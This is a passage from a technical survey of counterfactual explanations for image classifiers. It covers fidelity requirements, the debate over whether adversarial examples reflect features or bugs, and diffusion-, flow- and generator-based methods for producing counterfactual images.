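In 2019, Thibault Laugel and colleagues proposed calling a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the same class, and the classifier also assigns that class to every point on the path. A practical version replaces the path with a chain of points separated by small steps. The requirement is meant to exclude counterfactuals in isolated regions where the classifier assigns the target class without support from any real example.

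The requirement does not ensure fidelity. When a linear classifier separates two classes, a straight line between any two points in one class's region stays in that region. In the invented classifier with 3,000 faint coordinates, a straight line therefore connects the noisy image at distance 0.36 to the realistic image without the frame. The noisy image is justified if the training set contains one correctly classified image of that realistic kind. A four misclassified as a nine can also pass if gradually closing its gap produces a genuine nine and the classifier labels every image along the way "nine".

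## Whether unrealistic images can explain a classifier

Researchers use fidelity measures to reject unrealistic images because they assume such images cannot explain a classifier's decision. Three objections to using them as explanations support this assumption, but the objections do not all apply to the same images.

### Three objections

The invisibility objection is that a change nobody can see cannot explain the classifier to a viewer. When faint noise makes a classifier label the bare face "glasses", the altered image looks just like the original, so someone who compares the two learns only that the label can change.

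The extrapolation objection is that training fits a classifier's outputs to real images, so its outputs on unrealistic images depend on weights that no training image constrained. In the invented classifier with 3,000 faint coordinates, for example, those coordinates are 0 in every real image, so the training images don't constrain their weights. According to this objection, a noisy image therefore reveals an accident of training rather than a reason for the original decision.

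The no-alternative objection is that an explanation should compare the original image with something that could have happened instead. Wachter and colleagues require this when they ask for a "possible world". The person in the photograph could have worn glasses that day, but no camera would have recorded the noise computed to make an adversarial example.

| Changed image | Invisible change | Extrapolation | No real alternative |
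|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face with computed noise, labelled "glasses" | Yes | Depends on the noise | Yes |
| Bare face with slightly different sensor noise, labelled "glasses" | Yes | No | No |
| Bare face with crude painted glasses, labelled "glasses" | No | Probably | Yes |
| Static, labelled "glasses" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handwritten four with a narrowed gap, labelled "nine" | No | No | No |

A realism requirement therefore excludes the visible painted glasses but admits the invisible sensor noise.

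### Replies to the objections

Magnifying an invisible change can make it visible. Multiplying a shift of 0.0065 by 50 gives about 0.33, which is easy to see when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The result is usually a texture that nobody can name, so Browne and Swift's complaint about missing meaning still applies. Yet such patterns may not be completely meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images, although picking from a list is easier than working out what the classifier responded to.

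The no-alternative objection matters most to someone who wants to know what difference in the person would have changed the classifier's answer. It matters less to someone studying the classifier itself, because its response to a noisy image is as much a part of its behavior as its response to a photograph.

That reply doesn't answer the extrapolation objection, because facts about how a classifier treats noisy images may have no bearing on how it treats ordinary photographs. To answer the objection, one would have to show that the faint patterns in adversarial images also affect the classifier's decisions about ordinary photographs.

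### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if, for some γ > 0, it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

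E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature helps to classify real images, but a small change can reverse it.

The 3,000 faint coordinates would form such a feature if they varied in real photographs. Suppose each one averages 0.01 in faces with glasses and −0.01 in faces without, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single coordinate is almost useless for detecting glasses. But the sum of all 3,000 averages 30 or −30, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so its sign is wrong for about one photograph in 46 million. The scaled sum has an average y · f(x) of 0.98. Shifting every coordinate by 0.02 in the wrong direction changes this average to −0.98. Training for accuracy alone would tend to give the sum a large weight, although no viewer could see the shift.

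To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They chose a target class for each training image and made a small adversarial change so that the network assigned the image to that class. They then labelled the changed image with the target class, so a picture of a bird might be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

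One version of the experiment used random target classes, so the visible content of a picture gave no clue to its new label. In the other, every class had a fixed target. If all the birds are labeled "cat", for example, a network that learns from visible shapes should misclassify real birds as cats.

| Training images for the second network | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on real Restricted ImageNet images |
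|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, the second network never saw a bird labelled "bird". The images with that label showed other animals, with an invisible change towards "bird". The network still learned to classify many real birds correctly, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

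This weakens the extrapolation objection to noisy images. No camera records a bare face with a faint "glasses" pattern, but the pattern itself may occur in real photographs of people with glasses, and the classifier may use it there. If so, the noisy image would reveal something about how the classifier handles real photographs that a realistic counterfactual could hide.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Explanation methods that make assumptions about what looks natural may hide features that the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing how the model is trained. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and a classifier trained on it in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both normal and adversarial images.

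### Features and bugs

The experiment assumes that the small changes carry only faint features, but they may also carry weak traces of visible ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. After training on the images with random target labels, it classified 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so visible traces explain part of the random-target result. After training on the images with fixed targets, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh therefore considers the fixed-target result stronger evidence for non-robust features. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but this matches the table's figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so visible traces explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison implies. Goh also notes that a nonlinear classifier might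 find more.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial changes carry no useful features. The method changes an image so that one network assigns it to the target class while ten separately trained networks still recognise the original class. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, these images fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images from an ordinary attack with the same limit fooled a new network 52.1% of the time.

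Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial images classified 23.7% of real test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on the special ones. The second network had learned the visible shapes instead, since it gave 75.9% of the test images the shifted label that their shapes had carried in training. The balance between faint and visible features depends on the attack. Even the network trained on the ordinary images gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, at 40.4%, but when the attack limited Euclidean distance instead, the correct label was slightly more common, at 33.2% against 27.3%.

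Another of Nakkiran's examples contains no faint features. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. But after a network had learned to match 99.9% of the labels on 10,000 training images, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. An invisible change that flipped the answer for one of these pictures would show that the network had overfitted, but it wouldn't show which pattern the network uses to recognise white.

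In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that fixing the bugs would not eliminate the problem. They point out that Nakkiran's images don't fool other networks and that networks don't learn useful features from them, which fits their view that images with one property tend to have the other. In their own tests with five network designs, the designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

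Later work is consistent with both causes. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, for certain learning tasks, a network can learn features that generalise well and still be vulnerable to small changes, even with unlimited training data. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeats the relabelling test and finds that accuracy varies with how long the first network was trained, so the patterns depend on the network as well as the data. Judging by its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another rival explanation.

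The relabelling experiment trains networks on a whole set of images, so it cannot settle whether the change to a single noisy image contains a real pattern or a bug. If the same change fools most separately trained networks it is tried on, it probably uses a pattern in the data, although the viewer still doesn't know what the pattern is.

### When the generator supplies the explanation

A generator can make the change visible and realistic, but it can also add content that doesn't come from the classifier. Even with Väth and colleagues' random network, some images had recognisable features of the target class, which came from a helper. Altmeyer and colleagues raise the same concern about the convincing seven that they made from a nine with a variational autoencoder.

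Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is a plausible draw from what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. They obtain this distribution by treating the classifier as an energy-based model, in which low energy means high probability. The energy of image x for class t is minus the classifier's raw score for t, before the softmax, which gives

p_θ(x|t) ∝ exp(score of x for class t)

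where θ stands for the classifier's weights. To sample from this distribution, one starts with a random image and repeatedly changes it to raise the score, adding a little random noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of these samples. It has the same form as their implausibility measure, with samples from the classifier in place of real images.

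#### Energy and conformal terms

Their method, Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals (ECCCo), needs no generator. It solves

minimise over x′: loss(x′, t) + λ₁ · d(x′, x) + λ₂ · E(x′, t) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The loss enforces validity and the distance d enforces closeness. The energy E pulls the image towards what the classifier has learned about the target class, and Ω penalises uncertainty.

The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. One scores how badly the classifier's output fits the true label of each image in a set it did not train on, then finds a limit that, for example, 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is within the limit. An image between a seven and a nine might get both labels, whereas a clear seven should get one. ECCCo penalizes a smooth version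 of the set's size, so that a gradient search can reduce it.

#### Results

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ECCCo with Wachter's search, REVISE (the search through an autoencoder) and other methods. ECCCo+ restricts ECCCo's search to the main directions in which the data vary. The joint energy models in the table are classifiers that also learned to generate examples of each class. Lower values are better, and the scales for housing data and digits are not comparable.

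| Data and classifier | Measure | ECCCo | ECCCo+ | REVISE | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness | 3.69 | 3.88 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| | Implausibility | 1.94 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| California Housing, joint energy models | Unfaithfulness | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| | Implausibility | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Digits, simple network | Unfaithfulness | 0.243 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.247 |
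| | Implausibility | 0.420 | 0.306 | 0.301 | 0.344 |
| Digits, convolutional network | Unfaithfulness | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| | Implausibility | 0.387 | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.335 |

The housing results fit the idea that a faithful counterfactual should be only as plausible as the classifier allows. ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible for the ordinary networks, but they were more plausible than Wachter's for the joint energy models, which had learned more realistic classes.

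The evidence for images is much weaker. On digits, the unfaithfulness scores in the table differ by at most 0.005 for the simple network and 0.001 for the convolutional one, possibly because samples from these classifiers look so little like digits that every readable digit is about equally far from them. ECCCo also had the worst implausibility scores on digits, although Altmeyer and colleagues show it turning a three into a plausible five. They judge by eye that ECCCo+ makes better digits than REVISE, although REVISE has slightly better implausibility scores.

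The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo lowers an image's energy and the measure compares the image with low-energy samples. More seriously, the classifier's predictions do not determine the energy. Adding the same number to all ten raw scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A digit classifier modified to add 5 to every score whenever the top-left corner is bright would therefore give every image the same probabilities as before. But images with bright corners would now have lower energy, so a seven could need a bright corner to count as "faithful". Ordinary training does not directly favour either version of the classifier, whereas training a joint energy model does. The measure is therefore easier to justify for joint energy models than for the classifiers that people most often need to explain.

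### Faithfulness among real images

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) evaluate explanations using only the classifier's predictions. They treat an explanation as a claim about other inputs and measure how often the claim holds. If the explanation is x′, the closest input to x with a different label, the claim is that every input closer to x than x′ has the same label as x. The explanation's sufficiency is the probability that such a closer input, drawn from the data the classifier will be used on, has the same label as x.

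This measure partly supports the realistic counterfactual for the original invented classifier. Removing the frame gives a realistic image at distance 2, but the noisy image at distance 0.36 has the other label, so it is false that every image closer than 2 keeps the original label. All the real images closer than 2 do keep it, however, so the sufficiency is 1 if only real images count. The noisy image also has a sufficiency of 1, but the corresponding claim covers a much smaller range of real images.

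Since sufficiency depends on the data, the same explanation can be faithful in one setting and not in another. Dasgupta and colleagues split a table of census data into two populations and found that a related measure, consistency, differed between them for all four explanation methods they tried. Similarly, a new scanner or an attacker can cause an image classifier to receive, every day, a kind of image that never occurred in the test data. The classifier's behaviour on those images, which had seemed irrelevant, then starts to affect decisions.

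### An audit without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov et al., 2026) argues that checking a medical classifier does not require realistic images. A generator is itself a black box, so using one to explain a classifier explains one black box with another. A realistic picture of disease may also hide the evidence that the classifier uses. An auditor needs to know when a small change that looks nothing like disease makes the classifier predict disease.

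Their method starts with images that the classifier labels as diseased. A tool called ReX covers parts of each image, usually with black, and searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. A "complete" explanation must also change the label when those pixels are covered. To explain why the classifier calls another image healthy, the method takes these steps:

1. Find the closest diseased image in the reference set, by Euclidean distance.
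2. Collect the pixel values in that image's explanation and sort them.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the explanation's location or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the collected values, and query the classifier after each step.
5. If the label doesn't change within the distance limit, try a larger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered region if desired.

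Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 images of skin lesions. They used every image that had been classified as negative, including those in which the classifier had missed a tumour or a malignant lesion, because a clinician would not yet know which classifications were wrong.

With complete explanations, Kelly's method changed the label for 85% of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, or within 0.2 on a distance based on SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. For skin lesions, it changed 67% of the labels within an LPIPS distance of 0.48 or an SSIM-based distance of 0.21. A GAN and a diffusion method also changed many labels, but they altered the images much more. On the skin images, both changed more labels than Kelly's method once larger distances were allowed. The GAN's images resembled each other more than the originals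 did, which suggests that it had learned one standard change and applied it to every image.

These results support the claim that the method makes smaller changes, but adversarial attacks also make small changes. The method takes pixel values from a diseased image but not their arrangement, so a rectangle with the brightness of a tumour need not have a tumour's shape. ReX also finds its evidence by covering parts of images with black, which may make them unlike the images the classifier was trained on. A change of label therefore shows that altering the patch is enough to change the classifier's output for this image, but not that the classifier uses the same evidence in real scans.

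An auditor could use the altered image to form a hypothesis about the classifier. If brightening a patch of healthy tissue makes the classifier report a tumour, the auditor could collect real scans with bright patches that aren't caused by tumours and check whether it reports tumours there too. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

### When realistic images expose a shortcut

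Realistic counterfactuals can also reveal faults, particularly when a classifier relies on a visible feature that should not matter. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) give an example from toxicology in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Their classifier has to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicle in rats. The stages differ in their layers of cells, but later follicles also tend to be larger. Of 1,507 images, 776 show small early follicles and 459 show large late ones, so a rule that used only size would be right 82% of the time, but wrong about every large early follicle and every small late one.

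A counterfactual for this classifier made the follicle larger or smaller without changing the relevant cells. A biologist can see that the follicle's size should not affect the classification. Methods that highlight important pixels may miss the classifier's reliance on size, because size is not located in any particular pixel.

Bender and colleagues use this to repair classifiers. A teacher, either a person or another program, judges whether each counterfactual has changed the feature that should define the class. If it has, the image is labeled with the target class. Otherwise it keeps its original label. They then retrain the classifier with these images added. On the follicles, its average accuracy across the four combinations of stage and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, and the new counterfactuals changed the cells instead of the size.

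How well the repair worked depended on which method made the counterfactuals. The table gives the average accuracy across groups after training with 1,000 images and a strong false correlation. In the Square images, the brightness of a small square determines the class, but the background usually matches it. In the Smiling images, a copyright tag is correlated with smiling. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from different hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer.

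| Images | No repair | Repair with ACE | Repair with DiME | Repair with FastDiME | Repair with SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

All four methods use diffusion models. On the Square images, the classifier relied heavily on the background, yet ACE and DiME gave no improvement. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to searches that do not converge, produce too little variety or prefer changes that affect few pixels. SCE is their own earlier method, and accuracy after repair only indirectly measures how well a counterfactual exposes a fault. Still, an auditor who finds no shortcut with one method should not conclude that there is none.

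The person or program judging the images also has to know which features should matter. Someone unfamiliar with follicles might accept a larger follicle as one at a later stage. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's judgments with random answers on the Square images, retraining reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Realistic images are least likely to expose a faint shortcut. Because hospitals use different scanners and stains, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer. A changed stain colour is easy to see in a counterfactual, but a generator may smooth away a scanner's faint noise pattern. The resulting image could look reasonable while the classifier still relied on that pattern in real samples. An adversarial change might reveal this kind of feature.

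### Explanation, audit and security

Someone affected by a decision needs a visible change they can understand. Browne and Swift draw on a review by Tim Miller, which concludes that everyday explanations contrast one outcome with another, select a few causes and suit the listener. Thousands of tiny pixel changes are too many causes and do not suit the listener. Browne and Swift add that a decision about a loan or bail, unlike a predicted house price, cannot be checked against an independent truth, so the person affected has a greater need for an explanation.

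For someone receiving an explanation, a realistic image that gives the wrong reason may be worse than an unreadable one, because they have no cause to doubt it. With the "glasses" classifier, one can check the reason by photographing the same person with and without real glasses. If the label changes as it did in the counterfactual, this supports the explanation without relying on an image generator. If the classifier relies on patterns that nobody can see, telling the person so would be more honest than showing them a convincing face.

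An auditor can use both counterfactual and adversarial images, because the aim is to find faults in the classifier rather than to explain a decision to one person. Visible counterfactuals are better for checking whether size or a copyright tag affects the classifier's answer, and adversarial changes can test for sensitivity to faint patterns. The auditor still needs real images to find out how often a fault affects ordinary decisions.

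The three objections to unrealistic images are weak in a security test. An invisible change is more dangerous than a visible one, and an attacker can supply an image that no camera would record. It makes little difference to the victim whether the change exploits a useful feature or a bug. It matters more to an attacker who cannot access the network and has to build the attack on a copy, because Nakkiran's bugs almost never transferred to other networks.

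Useful but invisible features also create a risk during training. Nakkiran points out that an attacker who could alter every CIFAR-10 training image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, while leaving the labels correct, could make the trained classifier confuse classes in a chosen way, such as calling cats birds and dogs deer. The classifier would give the chosen wrong label about 43.7% of the time. Nakkiran infers this figure by relabelling the classes in the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, without running a separate attack.

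## How counterfactual images are generated

Methods for generating counterfactual images differ mainly in how they keep the image realistic. Some rely on the gradients of a robust classifier, and others search among the outputs of a generator. Most recent methods use the classifier to guide a diffusion or flow model as it turns noise into an image. For each method, it also matters which classifier the finished image explains.

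### Pixel search on robust classifiers

The simplest method is an adversarial attack on a robust classifier. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and others showed that following the pixel gradient of a single robust classifier is enough to synthesise recognisable images. Valentyn Boreiko and others later used the idea for counterfactuals. As Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe it, their search solves

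maximise over x′: p_cl(t | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₁.₅ ≤ δ

The L1.5 distance raises each absolute difference to the power 1.5, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 2/3. It is a compromise between L1 and L2.

Suppose robust training reduces the weight of each of the invented classifier's 3,000 faint coordinates from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the frame's weight at 1. The table shows the frame's share of the change in score when the search takes the shortest path to the boundary.

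| Distance | Ordinary weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100% | 100% |
| L1.5 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| L2 | 3% | 99.7% |

With the ordinary weights, L1.5 works better than L2, but imperceptible changes still account for three quarters of the effect on the classifier's output. With the robust weights, the choice of distance hardly matters because the gradient is already concentrated on the frame.

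The search guarantees only closeness, since it cannot go beyond δ. Raising the probability of the target class encourages validity, but the search may reach the limit before the label changes. The objective does not account for fidelity. Augustin and colleagues attribute the realism of these images purely to the robust classifier, and they warn of artefacts.

The resulting image explains the robust classifier. Showing it as an explanation of an ordinary classifier trained for the same task would be a mistake, because the two may use different features. Few people deploy robust classifiers because they are less accurate, but the same search on an ordinary classifier returns an adversarial example.

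### Search in a generator's latent space

A generator g turns a code z into an image, so one can search for a new code z′ instead of new pixels. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the common objective as

minimise over z′: loss(f(g(z′)), t) + λ · d(g(z), g(z′))

The loss is high when the classifier f does not assign the generated image to the target class t. The starting code z comes from an encoder if the generator has one, as a variational autoencoder does. For a GAN, a separate search must find a code that reproduces the photograph. The distance is measured from the reconstruction g(z), not from the photograph, so it does not count any detail lost in the reconstruction.

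Gradient descent then repeats the update

z′ ← z′ − η · Jᵀ · G

where η is the step size, G is the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, and J records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. A small step changes the image by about −η · J · Jᵀ · G. Multiplying by J · Jᵀ removes every pattern that the generator cannot produce. In the invented example, a generator that had learned the manifold perfectly would have u as its only code, so the search could change only the frame.

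Shalmali Joshi and others proposed REVISE, a search of this kind, in 2019. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others use a normalising flow as the generator and call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals. A diffeomorphism is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Because the flow is invertible, it reproduces the original image exactly, but it also has a code for every image, including the bare face with adversarial noise.

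A flow can still steer the search, because it stretches the directions in which real images vary and squeezes the others. Suppose a unit change in the code moves u by 1 but moves a faint coordinate by only 0.01. The update multiplies by this factor twice, once in Jᵀ and once in J, so a faint coordinate moves by 0.01² × 0.1 = 0.00001 for every 1 that u moves. All 3,000 together account for only 0.3% of the change in score. A flow therefore encourages fidelity but does not guarantee it. With an autoencoder or a GAN, the result is always an output of the generator, but this ensures fidelity only to the extent that all of the generator's outputs are realistic.

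In both cases λ sets the trade-off between validity and closeness, and neither is guaranteed. Cao and colleagues list several ways the search fails. It usually stops just after crossing the classifier's boundary, where a digit labelled "six" may still lack the features of a real six. It can stall where changes to the code barely affect the loss. With many classes, the path to the target may also pass through regions of other classes. A single code mixes what makes a digit a six with the writer's style, so changing one tends to change the other.

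Some methods avoid searching the latent space by training the generator with the classifier's output as an extra input. To produce a counterfactual, they keep the latent code, which holds the style, and switch the label. This avoids stalled gradients but requires training a new generator for each classifier. Latent search can reuse one generator for any classifier whose gradients are available, and its results explain that classifier to the extent that the generator can show the features the classifier responds to.

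### How diffusion guidance works

A diffusion model learns from images with added noise. After t steps of noise, a clean image x₀ has become

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n

where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A network learns to predict n from x_t. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and works back one step at a time. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve with variance Σ_t and mean

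μ(x_t) = (x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) · n̂(x_t)) / √(1 − b_t)

Here n̂(x_t) is the predicted noise and b_t is the variance of the noise at step t. The formula subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and rescales the result.

On its own, this produces a random realistic image. Classifier guidance steers it towards a class. By Bayes' theorem, the gradient of log p(x | t) is the gradient of log p(x) plus the gradient of log p(t | x). The diffusion model supplies the first term, and the classifier can supply the second. In practice, one shifts the mean of each step:

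μ′ = μ(x_t) + s · Σ_t · ∇ log p_cl(t | x_t)

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. Väth and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between variety and agreement with the class.

#### Why the classifier needs a clean image

An ordinary classifier has never seen images as noisy as x_t, so its gradient there may be meaningless. One could train a version of it on noisy images, but the results would then explain that version. DiME, by Guillaume Jeanneret and others, and DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, both appeared in 2022 and both give the classifier an estimate of the clean image instead. The simplest estimate solves the noise formula for x₀:

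x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · n̂(x_t)) / √a_t

DVCE uses this one-step estimate. To work out how to change the noisy image, it computes gradients back through the classifier and then the diffusion network, which takes a lot of memory. DiME gets a better estimate by running the whole denoising process to the end at every step. If it starts at step 60, these inner runs take about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps in total, consistent with the figure of around 1,800 in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. DiME skips the diffusion network when it computes gradients and instead divides the gradient at the clean image by √a_t. A later variant, FastDiME, replaces the inner runs with the one-step estimate.

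Computing the gradient through the diffusion network also filters it. In the invented example, every real image has 0 for each faint coordinate, so a perfect denoiser would return 0 for all of them, whatever the noisy image contained. Changing them in x_t would not affect x̂₀, so the classifier's weights on them could not influence the guidance. In practice the filtering is incomplete, because real denoisers are imperfect and real photographs do vary in faint ways. Augustin and colleagues found that guidance from Swin, an ordinary classifier, still produced hardly any visible change. For example, it barely altered a picture of a ladybird but raised the probability of "weevil" to 0.99.

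#### What a half-way start preserves

DVCE and DiME both start from a partly noised copy of the original image rather than from pure noise. DVCE adds noise up to step 100 of 200 and denoises from there. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives DiME's setting as step 60 of 200. According to Väth and colleagues, much of the original's rough structure survives, while the finer details can adapt to the target class.

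Large features survive the noise better than fine details because averaging over many pixels reduces the noise. Suppose a_t = 0.25, so the image has half its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The noise swamps any single pixel. But averaged over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, its standard deviation is 16 times smaller, about 0.05, so the position of the head and the light on one side of the face are still visible. The denoiser must preserve these features but can generate new details, which may include a spectacle frame.

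Starting half-way therefore favours images close to the original, even without a distance term. It also makes some explanations harder to generate. For example, if a classifier has learned to judge an ovarian follicle by its size, showing this requires changing the image's rough structure, which starting half-way tends to preserve.

#### The cone projection in DVCE

To get visible changes from an ordinary classifier, DVCE adds a robust helper. Let v be the gradient of the explained classifier and w the gradient of the helper, both computed through the clean estimate. If the angle between them is at most α, the method uses w. Otherwise it replaces w with

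w̃ = (u · w) u, where u = cos α · v/‖v‖ + sin α · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

and w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. The vector u lies on the edge of a cone around v, on the side facing w. Väth and colleagues give the angle as 30°. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), then u = (0.87, 0.5) and w̃ = (0.43, 0.25).

DVCE rescales this vector and the gradient of the L1 distance d to length 1 before combining them:

μ′ = μ(x_t) + Σ_t · ‖μ(x_t)‖ · (0.1 · w̃/‖w̃‖ − 0.15 · ∇d/‖∇d‖)

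The rescaling keeps the balance the same whether a classifier's gradients are steep or shallow, so Augustin and colleagues could use the same two weights for every image and classifier. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new weights for each image.

They state that for any α below 90°, following the projected gradient always raises the explained classifier's probability for the target. The formula does not quite ensure this. If v and w are 150° apart and α is 30°, then u · w is negative, so w̃ points backwards and following it lowers the probability. Such wide angles are probably rare, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90° apart.

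The angles between the two gradients tend to be large. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured them over 100 steps for 100 images and found that 97.73% were above 60°. The projection was therefore almost always active, and the paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone. With a 30° cone, the helper supplies a quarter of the squared length of each projected gradient. Its share of the visible change may be larger, since denoising removes much of the rest, which resembles noise. This fits the recognisable target features that appeared when Väth and colleagues "explained" a random network.

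In DVCE, the half-way start and the distance term encourage closeness, the diffusion model encourages fidelity, and both classifiers encourage validity, but none of these three requirements is a hard constraint.

#### Filtering an attack: ACE

ACE, which Jeanneret and others published in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack on the explained classifier and uses a diffusion model to filter the change, so the attack has to find a change that survives the filter. Adding noise to the attacked image hides faint patterns, and denoising restores only patterns typical of the diffusion model's training images. In the invented example, the attack lowers each faint coordinate by about 0.0065, which noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide. Removing the whole frame changes u by 2 and would survive.

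ACE first produces a draft, then compares it with the original pixel by pixel to make a mask of the regions that changed most. A second pass confines the edit to those regions. ACE has versions with an L1 and an L2 penalty, so both the penalty and the mask help keep the result close to the original. ACE uses no second classifier, which makes its result easier to attribute to the classifier being explained than DVCE's. But if that classifier relies on a pattern that the filter removes, ACE has to find another change that flips the label, and a viewer cannot tell that this has happened.

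#### XAIDIFF

Vaeth and colleagues built their algorithm, XAIDIFF, from the generative explainer problem. It shifts the mean of each denoising step as follows:

μ′ = μ(x_t) + Σ_t · ∇ [λ · log p_cl(t | x̂₀) − ‖x̂₀ − x‖₁]

The gradient is taken with respect to x_t, and each part of the formula corresponds to one requirement:

- μ(x_t), the diffusion model's own step, moves the image towards higher fidelity.
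- λ · log p_cl(t | x̂₀) moves it towards validity, since it grows with the classifier's probability for the target class.
- −‖x̂₀ − x‖₁ moves it towards closeness, since it grows as the clean estimate approaches the original x.

XAIDIFF starts from pure noise, which Vaeth and colleagues chose to avoid restricting the search and to get more varied results. The starting point contains nothing of the original image, so the L1 term alone has to restore the face, its pose and the background. But the method can also change coarse structure that starting from a partly noised image would preserve.

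The method of Vaeth and colleagues also needs no robust helper. It treats the guidance as a series of noisy gradient steps and applies Adam, the training algorithm that Wachter and colleagues used for tabular data. Adam keeps a running average m of each entry of the gradient and a running average r of its square, and makes the step for that entry proportional to m/√r. The averaging cancels out entries that keep changing sign and preserves steady ones.

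Adam also makes the steps more equal in size across pixels, which could favour adversarial changes, because a small but steady gradient entry moves its pixel as far as a large one does. If one applied Adam directly to the invented classifier, its first step would move the frame and every faint coordinate by the same amount, and the frame would supply only 1/301 of the change in score. Keeping adversarial noise out therefore depends mainly on the diffusion model.

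The face experiments used a small version of MobileNetV3 as the classifier, a standard network without robust training. The added glasses must have come from this network and the diffusion model together, since no other model was involved.

### Flow matching in LeapFactual

Flow matching replaces the random steps of a diffusion model with a smooth path. During training, a point moves at constant speed from random noise z₀ to the code z₁ of a real image. At time t, its position is (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁ and its velocity is z₁ − z₀. From many such pairs, a network learns to predict the average velocity at each position and time. Following the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 then turns noise into the code of a realistic image.

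In LeapFactual, Cao and colleagues also give the network the label that the explained classifier assigns to each training image. The network no longer has to store the class in the starting point, so the starting point comes to hold mainly what the label leaves open, such as handwriting style. This allows a two-part move, called a leap:

1. Lifting follows the flow backwards under the original label, which removes the features that go with that label.
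2. Landing follows it forwards under the target label, which adds the features of the target class.

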